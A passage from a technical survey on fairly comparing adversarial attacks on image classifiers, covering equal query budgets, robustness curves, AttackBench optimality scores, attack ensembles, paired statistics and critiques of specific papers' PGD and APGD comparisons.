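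The number of steps to failure might still help a tester decide where to use more computation. If many images fail only near the end of a run, a longer run will probably cause more images to fail. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) similarly uses measurements from a shallow test to study how comparisons between models change when the attack gets a larger budget.

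## Comparing attacks at an equal query budget

PGD with 100 restarts usually causes more errors than FGSM, but it takes thousands of times as much computation. To find out which attack is more efficient, a tester has to give both the same number of queries (forward and backward passes through the network). The answer can still depend on the perturbation budget, because one attack may be stronger at 4/255 and the other at 8/255.

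### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget. It starts at the clean accuracy, where the budget is 0, and falls as the budget grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed using these curves instead of accuracy at a single budget.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show why testing at one budget is not enough. They ran PGD on five small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained in different ways. The table shows the paper's error rates converted to accuracies.

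| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training has the highest accuracy at 1/255 and the lowest at 8/255. A researcher could therefore present it as better or worse than the robust loss just by choosing the budget. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

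In a review of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at only one perturbation budget. Testing at one budget makes it easy to miss that a model resists perturbations up to its training budget but little beyond it. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the robustness curves of two networks trained at a budget of 0.1 became steeper at about 0.1, which may be a sign of this kind of overfitting.

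### Minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

For each image $x_i$, the attack returns the size $d_i$ of the smallest successful perturbation it found. An image that the network misclassifies from the start has a distance of 0. Accuracy at every budget then follows from a single run:

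$$\mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d_i > \epsilon\big]$$

Suppose an attack finds perturbations of size 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09 for four images, and the network misclassifies a fifth image without any attack. Accuracy is then 80% at a perturbation budget of 0, 60% at 0.02, 20% at 0.05 and 0% at 0.09. A better attack might find smaller perturbations, so the accuracy measured at each budget is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

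FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is a minimum-norm attack. Under the ℓ∞ norm, its linear approximation puts the boundary with a wrong class *j* at a distance of

$$\frac{|z_j - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\|_1}$$

If the true class's logit leads another by 2 and the absolute entries of the gradient of that difference sum to 50, the estimated distance to the boundary between the two classes is 2/50 = 0.04. If the network were linear, an FGSM step on the difference would need exactly this budget to reach the boundary. FAB moves to the nearest estimated boundary, choosing a point that is also close to the original image. Whenever the network misclassifies that point, FAB records its distance from the original and moves a tenth of the way back to look for a closer adversarial example.

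### Searching for the smallest budget with FGSM

A fixed-budget attack can do the same job if the tester runs it at several budgets and searches for the smallest one that works. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use the following search, which starts at 1/255 for the ℓ∞ norm:

1. Run the attack at the current budget.
2. If it fails, double the budget. If it succeeds, halve it.
3. Once there is one budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds, try the midpoint between them.
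4. Keep halving the interval until the search has used its set number of trials, usually ten.

Suppose FGSM fools the network on some image at every perturbation budget from 5.3/255 upwards. In units of 1/255, it fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. The next trials are 6 (success), 5 (failure), 5.5 (success), 5.25 (failure), 5.375 (success) and 5.3125 (success). After these ten trials, the recorded distance is 5.3125/255.

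At a budget of 8/255, this search is at least as strong as ordinary FGSM. It tries 8/255 unless FGSM has already succeeded at a smaller budget, so it succeeds on every image that ordinary FGSM does. It also succeeds on images where FGSM works at 2/255 but overshoots at 8/255. The search can still miss the smallest successful budget, because it assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at all larger ones, which is often false for FGSM.

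The search also computes more gradients than it needs to. FGSM's direction depends only on the gradient at the original image, so one gradient would be enough for all the trials. The programs in AttackBench used 20 backward and 40 forward passes per image, which suggests they ran 20 trials and recomputed the same gradient each time.

### FAB and PGD with the same number of passes

In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) made an early comparison of FAB and PGD using the same number of passes through the network. They counted two forward passes and one backward pass for each FAB iteration, and one of each for PGD, so they gave FAB 100 iterations and PGD 150, for 300 passes per run. Both attacks had 100 restarts. The table shows accuracy on the first 1,000 test images for two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Mądry and colleagues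 had trained the MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

| Network | Budget | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| | 6/255 | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| | 8/255 | 29.6% | 23.3% |
| | 10/255 | 22.4% | 14.4% |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| | 0.3 | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| | 0.325 | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| | 0.35 | 13.8% | 23.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks are equally strong at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but FAB is 6.3 points stronger at 8/255. On MNIST, PGD is stronger at every perturbation budget, by the largest margin just above 0.3. Testing the MNIST network only at 0.3 would miss its weakness to slightly larger perturbations, since its accuracy under PGD drops from 87.6% at 0.3 to 13.8% at 0.35.

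Averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with five budgets each, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 46.1% for PGD and 45.5% for FAB. FAB's advantage was far larger for ℓ2 attacks, where average accuracy was 44.9% for PGD and 35.6% for FAB.

Croce and Hein gave PGD one advantage by tuning its step size on these kinds of networks. But PGD had to use the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. The vanishing gradient explains most of the gap on another CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB.

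Attacks given the same number of passes also took different amounts of time. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took 31,900 seconds for five perturbation budgets, or about 6,400 seconds per budget. FAB covered all five in a single run of 12,093 seconds. FAB was 2.6 times as fast for all five budgets, but PGD was almost twice as fast for a single budget. FAB probably takes longer per run because it computes a gradient for every class, which the count treats as a single backward pass.

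### AttackBench and its optimality score

Cinà and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to 102 implementations, 33 of them for the ℓ∞ norm, of about 20 attacks. The implementations came from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks: one without a defence, one with a certified defence, one trained to have low confidence on attacked images, the k-winners-take-all network and one with recent adversarial training. They also ran a smaller set of tests on four ImageNet networks.

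Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps of PGD. A wrapper around the network counted the queries. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could make no further progress. The wrapper also kept the smallest successful perturbation, because some attack programs return only the last one they tried.

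To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare its robustness curve with the best curve known for the same network. They build the best curve by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero, ρ(0) the clean accuracy, and *A* the area under a curve between 0 and ε₀. The optimality of an attack is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

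The product ρ(0)ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds within ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the best known result on every image scores 1. Suppose that a network has a clean accuracy of 0.9, that ε₀ is 0.1, and that the areas are 0.05 for the attack and 0.03 for the best curve. Then

$$\xi = \frac{0.09-0.05}{0.09-0.03} = \frac{0.04}{0.06} \approx 0.67$$

The area under a curve is also the average distance over all images, if failures count as ε₀. In this example, the attack's perturbations are on average about two-thirds larger than the best known ones, which is a bigger difference than one might expect from the score.

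The score depends on the image that is hardest to attack, because that image sets ε₀. If one image in 10,000 resisted every attack up to a budget of 0.2, the two areas would hardly change, but the score would rise to 0.13/0.15, or 0.87. This makes scores for different networks hard to compare, even though the formula is meant to put them on a common scale.

The score also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. If a new attack reduced the best area from 0.03 to 0.02, the score in the example would fall from 0.67 to 0.57 without any change in the attack being scored. This will happen, because Cinà and colleagues promise to update their public ranking as new attacks appear. An attack with a score of 1 has only matched the best result in the pool, and every attack in the pool may have missed smaller perturbations.

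### How FGSM and APGD scored

The published scores are percentages, averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks. In the ℓ∞ tests, FGSM scored 62.9 and the targeted version of APGD scored 97.6, the highest score. FGSM used 60 queries per image and APGD used about 1,200. The listed running times for the slowest network were 7.9 seconds for FGSM and 626 seconds for APGD.

These figures show how much an attack can improve with more queries, but they don't compare the two algorithms at an equal number of queries. FGSM used only 60 of the 2,000 queries allowed. An equal comparison would need PGD's score at 60 queries, which allows about three steps at each of ten budgets.

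The detailed results include an iterative attack, the trust-region attack, that used about as few queries as FGSM. It moves in steps short enough for its local approximation of the network to hold. On the undefended network, it scored 84.9 with 24 queries, while FGSM scored 56.2 with 60. On the network with recent adversarial training, one version scored 91.4 with 65 queries, compared with 60.3 for FGSM. Even a tester limited to about 60 queries per image would have done better with several well-chosen steps than with repeated trials of FGSM.

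FGSM's score varied from 51.8 on the k-winners-take-all network to 84.1 on the network with a certified defence. The AdvLib library's version of FAB varied even more, which its average can obscure. It scored between 96.6 and 98.4 on four of the networks and 0.6 on k-winners-take-all.

One library's APGD program stopped after a single forward pass and broke none of the images that the network had classified correctly, so its score under the formula should be 0. Its published scores instead range from 56.4 to 66.0 and average 61.3, almost the same as FGSM's. The published calculation must therefore have treated at least some failures differently from the formula. This probably affects FGSM's score much less, because FGSM eventually succeeded on 97.6% of the images. Still, the order of attacks that nearly always succeed is more reliable than the exact scores, particularly the low ones.

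### Different programs for the same attack

Implementations of the same attack often perform very differently. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97 and the original code scored 39.1. Under the ℓ2 norm, the scores were 95.9 and 36.2. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, whereas AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio by default.

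That may not be the whole explanation, because the two programs had almost equal scores on CIFAR-10, with the original slightly ahead. Running both programs with the same loss on ImageNet would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done so.

They traced other differences to how programs spend their queries:

- The ART library runs APGD from five starting points by default, while the original uses one. The restarts use up queries at the early trial budgets, so the search ends before it has tried smaller ones. ART's version scored 77.5 under the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 97.5 for the original. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, it scored about 26 instead of 90.9.
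- Some versions of FAB and of the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. Computing the gradient of the difference would take one backward pass instead of two.
- A few programs crashed. One version of DeepFool, for example, failed on images whose label was equal to the number of classes.

On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, five libraries' implementations of plain PGD scored between 77.4 and 96.9, even though each took about 1,000 steps. Default step sizes are a likely cause of this spread, since a step that suits a perturbation budget of 8/255 is much too large at 1/255. On the network with recent adversarial training, the same five implementations scored between 94.6 and 97.9.

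One fair objection is that default settings put some attacks at a disadvantage. A researcher who knows APGD would not use most of a limited query budget on restarts. The low scores fairly measure what users get when they download a program and run it unchanged, but they are poor evidence about the algorithm, which is better judged by its best implementation.

Running time also depended on the program. Five FGSM programs scored the same on the undefended network with nearly the same number of queries, but one took 7.8 seconds and the others took 30 to 32. The targeted APGD attack took 626 seconds with the original code and 169 with AdvLib, and the scores were 99.5 and 99.4. AdvLib was the only library that allowed a separate budget for each image in a batch, which probably explains much of its speed in a search over budgets. The fastest FGSM program was about 80 times as fast as the original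 APGD code and 22 times as fast as AdvLib's version.

Fixed-budget attacks have another disadvantage in AttackBench, because they must divide their 2,000 queries among all the perturbation budgets tried. PGD gets about 100 steps at each. A test that measured accuracy only at 8/255 could use all the queries there, for more steps or restarts. Despite this disadvantage, APGD ranked first in the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, ahead of attacks designed to minimize the norm.

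### Choosing an ensemble for a query budget

No attack scored 100, so a combination should do better than any of them alone. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for dividing a limited number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks. They first ran every attack in their pool for up to 1,000 queries per image, with random restarts and with specific target classes, and recorded the distance every 10 queries. From these records, a greedy algorithm built the ensemble:

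1. Start with no queries assigned to any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its share to any higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each increase would add to the ensemble's average optimality, and divide by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the increase with the highest result, and repeat until the query budget is used up or no increase helps.

Suppose the ensemble's optimality is 0.90. One increase would raise it to 0.95 with 500 more queries, and another would raise it to 0.93 with 100 more. The gains per query are 0.0001 and 0.0003, so the algorithm makes the second increase first.

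This process produced the ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones. For the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest ensemble consists mainly of a new version of APGD that adjusts the budget for each image as it runs. The ensemble uses 2,400 queries for that attack with the difference-of-logits loss, 800 for the same attack with cross-entropy and 800 for the Fast Minimum-Norm attack.

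The ensembles were built on 17 networks and tested on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. Average optimality on the two groups of networks differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the ensembles were not effective only on the networks used to build them. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks.

| Norm | Optimality at least as high as AutoAttack's | Accuracy at the standard budget no higher than AutoAttack's | Average accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
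|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles are clearly stronger than AutoAttack for the ℓ2 norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, which most tests on CIFAR-10 use, which is stronger depends on whether the tester wants results for the whole curve or for a single budget. At the standard budget, AutoAttack did slightly better with fewer queries.

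The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack across the whole ℓ∞ curve is also very small. On one CIFAR-10 network, for example, the ensemble's optimality was 99.75% and AutoAttack's was 99.62%. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where a curve flattens out as it falls, a straight line between two points lies above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This error could be as large as the ensemble's advantage.

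For the ℓ∞ norm, tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised average optimality on the held-out networks only from 99.29% to 99.57%. But these percentages are relative to the pool, which contains only gradient attacks with full access to the network. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't properly test defences that mask their gradients. On a network with such a defence, an ensemble could come close to 100% while missing most of the errors that a random search would find. The query budgets also exclude running the whole pool on the 17 training networks, although a tester who uses the finished ensembles doesn't have to repeat that step.

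### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank their 30 networks at ten different perturbation budgets. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two under the ℓ∞ norm. Some movement is inevitable, because the ranking approaches the order of clean accuracy as the budget approaches 0, and at very large budgets it depends on the few images still classified correctly. Beyond the standard ℓ∞ budget, they found only one pair of networks whose curves crossed.

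The Defense Optimality Index gives a single ranking of the networks. It is the area under each network's curve divided by the area under a "defence frontier", which uses the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieved for each image. A network that is the most robust on every image scores 100%. Like the score for attacks, the index changes when the pool changes.

An average over budgets can be misleading about robustness at a single budget. Two CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 71.1% and 58.9% under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their accuracy curves cross at a larger budget, and the second network scores slightly higher on the index, at 60.4% compared with 59.5%. If the threat model limits the attacker to 0.5, the first network is better by 12 points, and its weakness at larger budgets doesn't matter. If the perturbation size is unknown, the two curves are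 more useful than either the index or the accuracy at 0.5.

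## Errors in testing a fast attack against a slow one

A comparison between a fast attack and a slow one can be misleading even when both have the same query budget. A paper that proposes a fast attack usually runs the slow one itself as a baseline, and a poor setting for that baseline can produce a difference that has nothing to do with how good the attacks are. How much this matters depends on what the paper claims.

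### Three claims for a fast attack

To support a claim that its attack finds more errors than PGD, a paper needs to show that the attack leaves accuracy lower than a well-tuned PGD does on the same images and at the same perturbation budget. The evidence is most convincing when the baseline had more computation than the new attack. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) offers evidence of this kind, with APGD as the baseline. Its attack, ACG, uses APGD's rule for the step size but replaces each gradient with a mixture of the current gradient and the previous search direction. With five runs of 100 steps each, ACG found more errors than APGD on 63 of 64 robust networks, usually by less than one percentage point. A single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD on three-quarters of the networks. On the network with the largest difference, one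 run of ACG took 7 minutes and left 46.6% of the images correctly classified, while five runs of APGD took 22 minutes and left 50.3%.

Another common claim is that a fast attack finds as many errors in less time. This claim needs a margin, because two attacks rarely find exactly the same number. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) compares a new untargeted attack with the much slower targeted version of APGD. The new attack starts with the cross-entropy loss and then switches to the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). On one CIFAR-10 network, it left 67.44% of images correctly classified after 275 seconds, compared with 67.29% after 1,938 seconds for targeted APGD. The shortfall was under 0.2 percentage points in 11 of 12 tests, but 0.70 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. With a margin of half a point,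 the claim holds in every test except the one on SVHN.

A paper may also make the weaker claim that its attack ranks models in the same order as PGD. Testing this requires many models, since two unrelated rankings of three models agree one time in six by chance. The fast attack should also match PGD's ranking more closely than clean accuracy does, since clean accuracy takes almost no compute to measure.

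### Handicapping PGD

Twenty PGD steps of 0.01 from the clean image can change a pixel by at most 0.2. If the budget is 0.3, PGD can't use all of it, while FGSM changes pixels by the full 0.3 in one step. FGSM may then cause more errors just because it makes larger changes.

A random start only partly solves this. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) used these settings with a random start to attack a small MNIST network at budgets up to 0.3. At a budget of 0.3, a background pixel with value 0 starts between 0 and 0.3, or at 0 if its random shift is negative. It can reach 0.3 only if it starts at 0.1 or higher, which happens one time in three.

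The step size can determine which attack appears stronger. Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at three step sizes, using the cross-entropy loss and five runs of 100 steps for each attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 62.0% under APGD, 66.8% under PGD with a step of ε/4, and 57.3% under PGD with a step of 2ε. Testing PGD only at ε/4 would therefore make APGD look almost five points stronger, while testing it only at 2ε would make APGD look almost five points weaker. On most of the other networks, 2ε was the worst of the three step sizes, so no single step size is fair to PGD on every network.

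A comparison can also mislead if the two attacks use different losses. Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran APGD on a CIFAR-100 network with two losses and got 48.12% accuracy with cross-entropy and 43.92% with DLR, in almost the same time. If a new attack used DLR and the PGD baseline used cross-entropy, the new attack could appear about four points stronger even if its search method were no better.

When two attacks are close, giving only one of them extra restarts can reverse their ranking. On one CIFAR-100 network in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, accuracy after one run was 27.88% under ACG and 27.90% under APGD. Five runs of APGD reduced it to 27.75%, so APGD would look better if ACG were run only once. Five runs of ACG reduced it to 27.53%.

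### Budgets that hide the difference

If both attacks reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero, they look equally strong. The results of Hummel and colleagues show how much the apparent difference between the attacks depends on the perturbation budget. Their network had a clean accuracy of 98.63%. The last column divides the drop in accuracy under FGSM by the drop under PGD.

| Budget | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Gap | FGSM's drop as a share of PGD's |
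|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.1 points | 91% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.1 points | 76% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.5 points | 60% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.7 points | 58% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.9 points | 76% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.3 points | 99% |

At a budget of 0.15 on MNIST, one-step FGSM left almost twice as many images correctly classified as twenty-step PGD did. The gap was small at 0.02, where hardly any image was vulnerable to either attack, and at the standard budget of 0.3. A tester who used only 0.3 might therefore conclude that one step was nearly as good as twenty.

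Hummel and colleagues conclude that PGD was the stronger attack. PGD couldn't reach the full perturbation limit of 0.3, but this doesn't undermine their conclusion, because it still outperformed the fast attack. However, they tested only one undefended network, so their results can't show how the two attacks compare on adversarially trained networks or whether both attacks rank models in the same order.

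### Scoring and reporting errors

Some programs score only the last image of a PGD run. Suppose PGD ends up alternating between two images, and the network misclassifies only one of them. Whether the program counts the attack as a success then depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. FGSM produces only one image, so this mistake can lower the measured success rate of PGD but not of FGSM.

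Averaging over restarts is also unfair to PGD. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, averaging the 20 runs of 40-step PGD would have given about 93.2%, the same as a single run, and made the other 19 runs seem useless. Combining the runs image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them, gave 90.4%. Averaging is still the right way to measure how much results vary between runs. Hummel and colleagues used five random starts for this at a budget of 0.15 and found a mean of 32.44%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. Combining the same five runs image by image would give an upper bound on robust accuracy of 32.36% or less.

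Papers may also test on different images. Croce and Hein warn that some of the published accuracies they list come from only part of the test set. With a sample of 1,000 images, the sampling error is larger than many of the differences between attacks. Some papers also leave out images that the network misclassifies before the attack. If a network has 90% clean accuracy and 45% accuracy under attack, such a paper would report 50%, and a reader could easily compare that with a 45% that another paper measured over all its test images.

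Wrong pixel scaling changes the attack's budget, and the reported settings don't show it. Many programs divide CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, before passing them to the network. If the attack applies a budget of 8/255 to these rescaled values, it can change each original pixel by only about 2/255.

A tester must also attack the model they score. Hummel and colleagues tested a defence that rounds each pixel to one of 16 grey levels, and accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.15 rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they generated the PGD images using the network without the rounding, and an attack that accounted for the rounding might remove much of the gain. They rightly present the defence as only an illustration.

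Measuring how much time a fast attack saves requires an efficient PGD baseline. Cycle detection reduced PGD's running time by 93% on R18-ddpm, a CIFAR-10 network. On that network, an attack ten times as fast as ordinary PGD would be slower than PGD with cycle detection.

### Statistics for attacks on the same images

Suppose a tester runs a fast and a slow attack on the same 1,000 images. The fast attack leaves 56.0% correct and the slow one 50.0%. The two percentages don't reveal how often the attacks disagree, so the tester should count four kinds of image:

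| | Slow attack fails | Slow attack succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack fails | 495 | 65 | 560 |
| Fast attack succeeds | 5 | 435 | 440 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

(Images that the network misclassifies without any attack count as successes for both.)

Let *b* = 65 be the number of images that only the slow attack breaks, *c* = 5 the number that only the fast one breaks, and *N* = 1,000. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, or 6.0 points, and its standard error is

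$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{70 - 3.6}}{1000} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

If the tester had used a separate random sample of 1,000 images for each attack, the standard error would be

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{1000} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{1000}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the difference between the attacks is 4.4 to 7.6 points when both are run on the same images, and 1.6 to 10.4 points when each is run on a separate sample. Sharing images narrows the interval because an image that is easy for one attack is usually easy for the other. Separate samples would need about 7,500 images per attack to give the same precision.

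The 70 disagreements also provide a simple test of whether the attacks are equally strong. If the attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The slow attack would then succeed in about 35 of them, with a standard deviation of about 4, but it succeeded in 65.

The fast attack is clearly weaker, but it broke five images that the slow attack missed. Taking the worst result for each image therefore lowers the bound on robust accuracy from 50.0% to 49.5%. Real attacks also complement each other. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares APGD with ReACG, a successor to ACG. On some networks where APGD gave the lower accuracy, ReACG still broke images on which APGD failed.

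Pairing matters most when the difference is small. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* found that, averaged over CIFAR-10 networks, ACG alone broke 0.68% of the images and APGD alone broke 0.06%. On 10,000 images, these percentages correspond to 68 and 6 images, a difference of 0.62 points. Treating the two results as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The paired standard error is about 0.09 points, so on a network with these counts ACG's advantage would be small but almost certainly not due to chance.

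A tester can claim that two attacks find equally many errors only if the confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin set beforehand. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only the slow attack fools the classifier on 12 and only the fast one does on 10. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, but the 95% interval reaches 1.1 points in the slow attack's favour, so a tester with a margin of one point couldn't yet claim that the attacks were equal. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the interval would reach only 0.5 points.

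None of these standard errors allows for a badly chosen step size or a mistake in the program.

### The dispute over APGD and cycle detection

In their 2025 paper on cycle detection, Doldo and colleagues claim that PGD with a fixed step size is often stronger than APGD. They gave each attack at most 500 steps per image and used the cross-entropy loss for both. They divided APGD's steps among five runs, but ran PGD only once, with a step size of ε/4, and stopped it when a cycle was detected.

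| Network | APGD | PGD with cycle detection | PGD steps per unbroken image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Carmon2019 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 345 |
| XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 44 |
| R18-ddpm | 58.38% | 59.61% | 35 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 41 |
| WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 37 |
| Improving-edm | 56.48% | 45.02% | 495 |
| Improving-trades | 51.01% | 40.30% | 495 |

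On four of the seven networks, APGD's figure is 7 to 11 points higher than PGD's. One of these figures, 69.35% for APGD on Carmon2019, contradicts earlier measurements. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 61.74% on the same network with a single 100-step run of APGD, and 61.47% with five such runs. Their PGD, with a step of ε/4 and five runs, gave 61.86%. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* later reported results equivalent to 60.41% for five runs of APGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, close to Croce and Hein's 60.48% with that loss. The PGD results therefore agree across papers, and the 69.35% for APGD is the only outlier.

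Several possible explanations don't fit:

- The number of images is not the cause. The 2025 paper's step counts imply that it used all 10,000 test images, as Croce and Hein did.
- Both papers used the released network, with a clean accuracy of 89.69%, at a budget of 8/255.
- Both used cross-entropy to get these figures, and other losses changed APGD's result on this network by only about one point.
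- A general mistake in APGD's settings should have affected every network. But on WRN-70-16, the 48.41% is close to the 48.12% that Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured, apparently on the same network.
- The network design doesn't explain the pattern either, because XCiT-L12 has a large gap on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced Carmon2019's accuracy to 66.63% in the 2020 tests. A working APGD is unlikely to do worse than that with 500 gradient steps. The most likely explanation is a mistake in running APGD, or in recording its results, on some of the networks. The cause is unknown, but anyone could check by running APGD again, since both the network and the attack program are public.

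The high figures also change the ranking of the three CIFAR-10 networks. XCiT-L12 is the least robust under PGD but the most robust under APGD.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that the 2020 comparison put PGD at a disadvantage. Croce and Hein had divided PGD's 500 steps into five runs of 100. If a run starts to cycle after 35 steps, the other 65 are wasted and could have been used for a run from a new starting point.

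This objection is fair, but the extra starting points lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks by less than 0.3 points. On Carmon2019, most unbroken images start cycling long after step 100, so most of the short runs would have wasted no steps. On R18-ddpm, cycles start early enough to allow about 14 starting points instead of five, but accuracy under APGD was still about a point lower.

The argument that PGD saves computation is much stronger. On R18-ddpm, PGD with cycle detection took 35 steps per unbroken image, compared with 500 for APGD, and the accuracy it measured was only 1.2 points higher. But APGD doesn't always need 500 steps. On Carmon2019, a single 100-step run of APGD in 2020 found more errors than PGD did in 2025 with an average of 345 steps per unbroken image.

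APGD was stronger on two of the three networks without a large gap, and PGD was stronger on the third. The lead of 0.22 points on WRN-70-16 is too small to interpret without the paired counts. Doldo and colleagues also report that DLR and cross-entropy gave only marginally different results, whereas Al-Najjar and Jelasity found a difference of 4.2 points on WRN-70-16. Using cross-entropy for both attacks is fair, but it doesn't show how strong APGD can be. Doldo and colleagues recommend using several attacks and running PGD with cycle detection first, which is sensible whichever attack is stronger.

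### A comparison with unequal budgets

Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, attacked five undefended networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. PGD did less damage than FGSM on several of them, but the settings favored FGSM, which had a perturbation budget of 0.2 compared with 0.1 for PGD. PGD also took 40 steps of 0.001, so the steps could move a pixel by at most 0.04, a fifth of the change FGSM made. A random start could move pixels further, but that movement would be mostly noise. So the results can't show which attack is stronger at an equal budget.

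The study has a similar problem with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and should succeed on almost every image if it runs for long enough. The attack reduced the accuracy of a VGG11 network on MNIST by only two points, more likely because it was limited to 10 iterations than because the network was robust. DeepFool, which also has no fixed limit on perturbation size, could run for up to 100 iterations and reduced the same network's accuracy by 93 points.

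The comparison between networks is also unreliable. Zarras et al. measure an attack's impact as the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls, which can make a network look robust because its accuracy was already low. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy by 11 points, from 18% to 7%, and that of a simple convolutional network by 44 points, from 61% to 17%. VGG11 also received MNIST images enlarged from 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 pixels, which apparently gave the attacker 64 times as many pixels to change.

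The LeNet network is listed with a clean accuracy of 91% on MNIST and a loss of 93 points under DeepFool, which is impossible because accuracy can't fall below zero. The listed error rate on clean images is 6%, so the clean accuracy was probably 94%.

Zarras et al. ran every attack five times and averaged the results. Repetition measures random variation, but all five runs had the same unequal budgets. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer called the study's statistical evaluation superficial and another asked for the missing attack settings, but none of the published comments mentions the unequal budgets. The request was still valuable, because readers can find the problem only if the paper lists its attack settings.

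### A protocol for comparing two attacks

1. Write down the claim before running anything. If the claim is that the attacks find equally many errors, choose the largest acceptable shortfall, such as half a percentage point.
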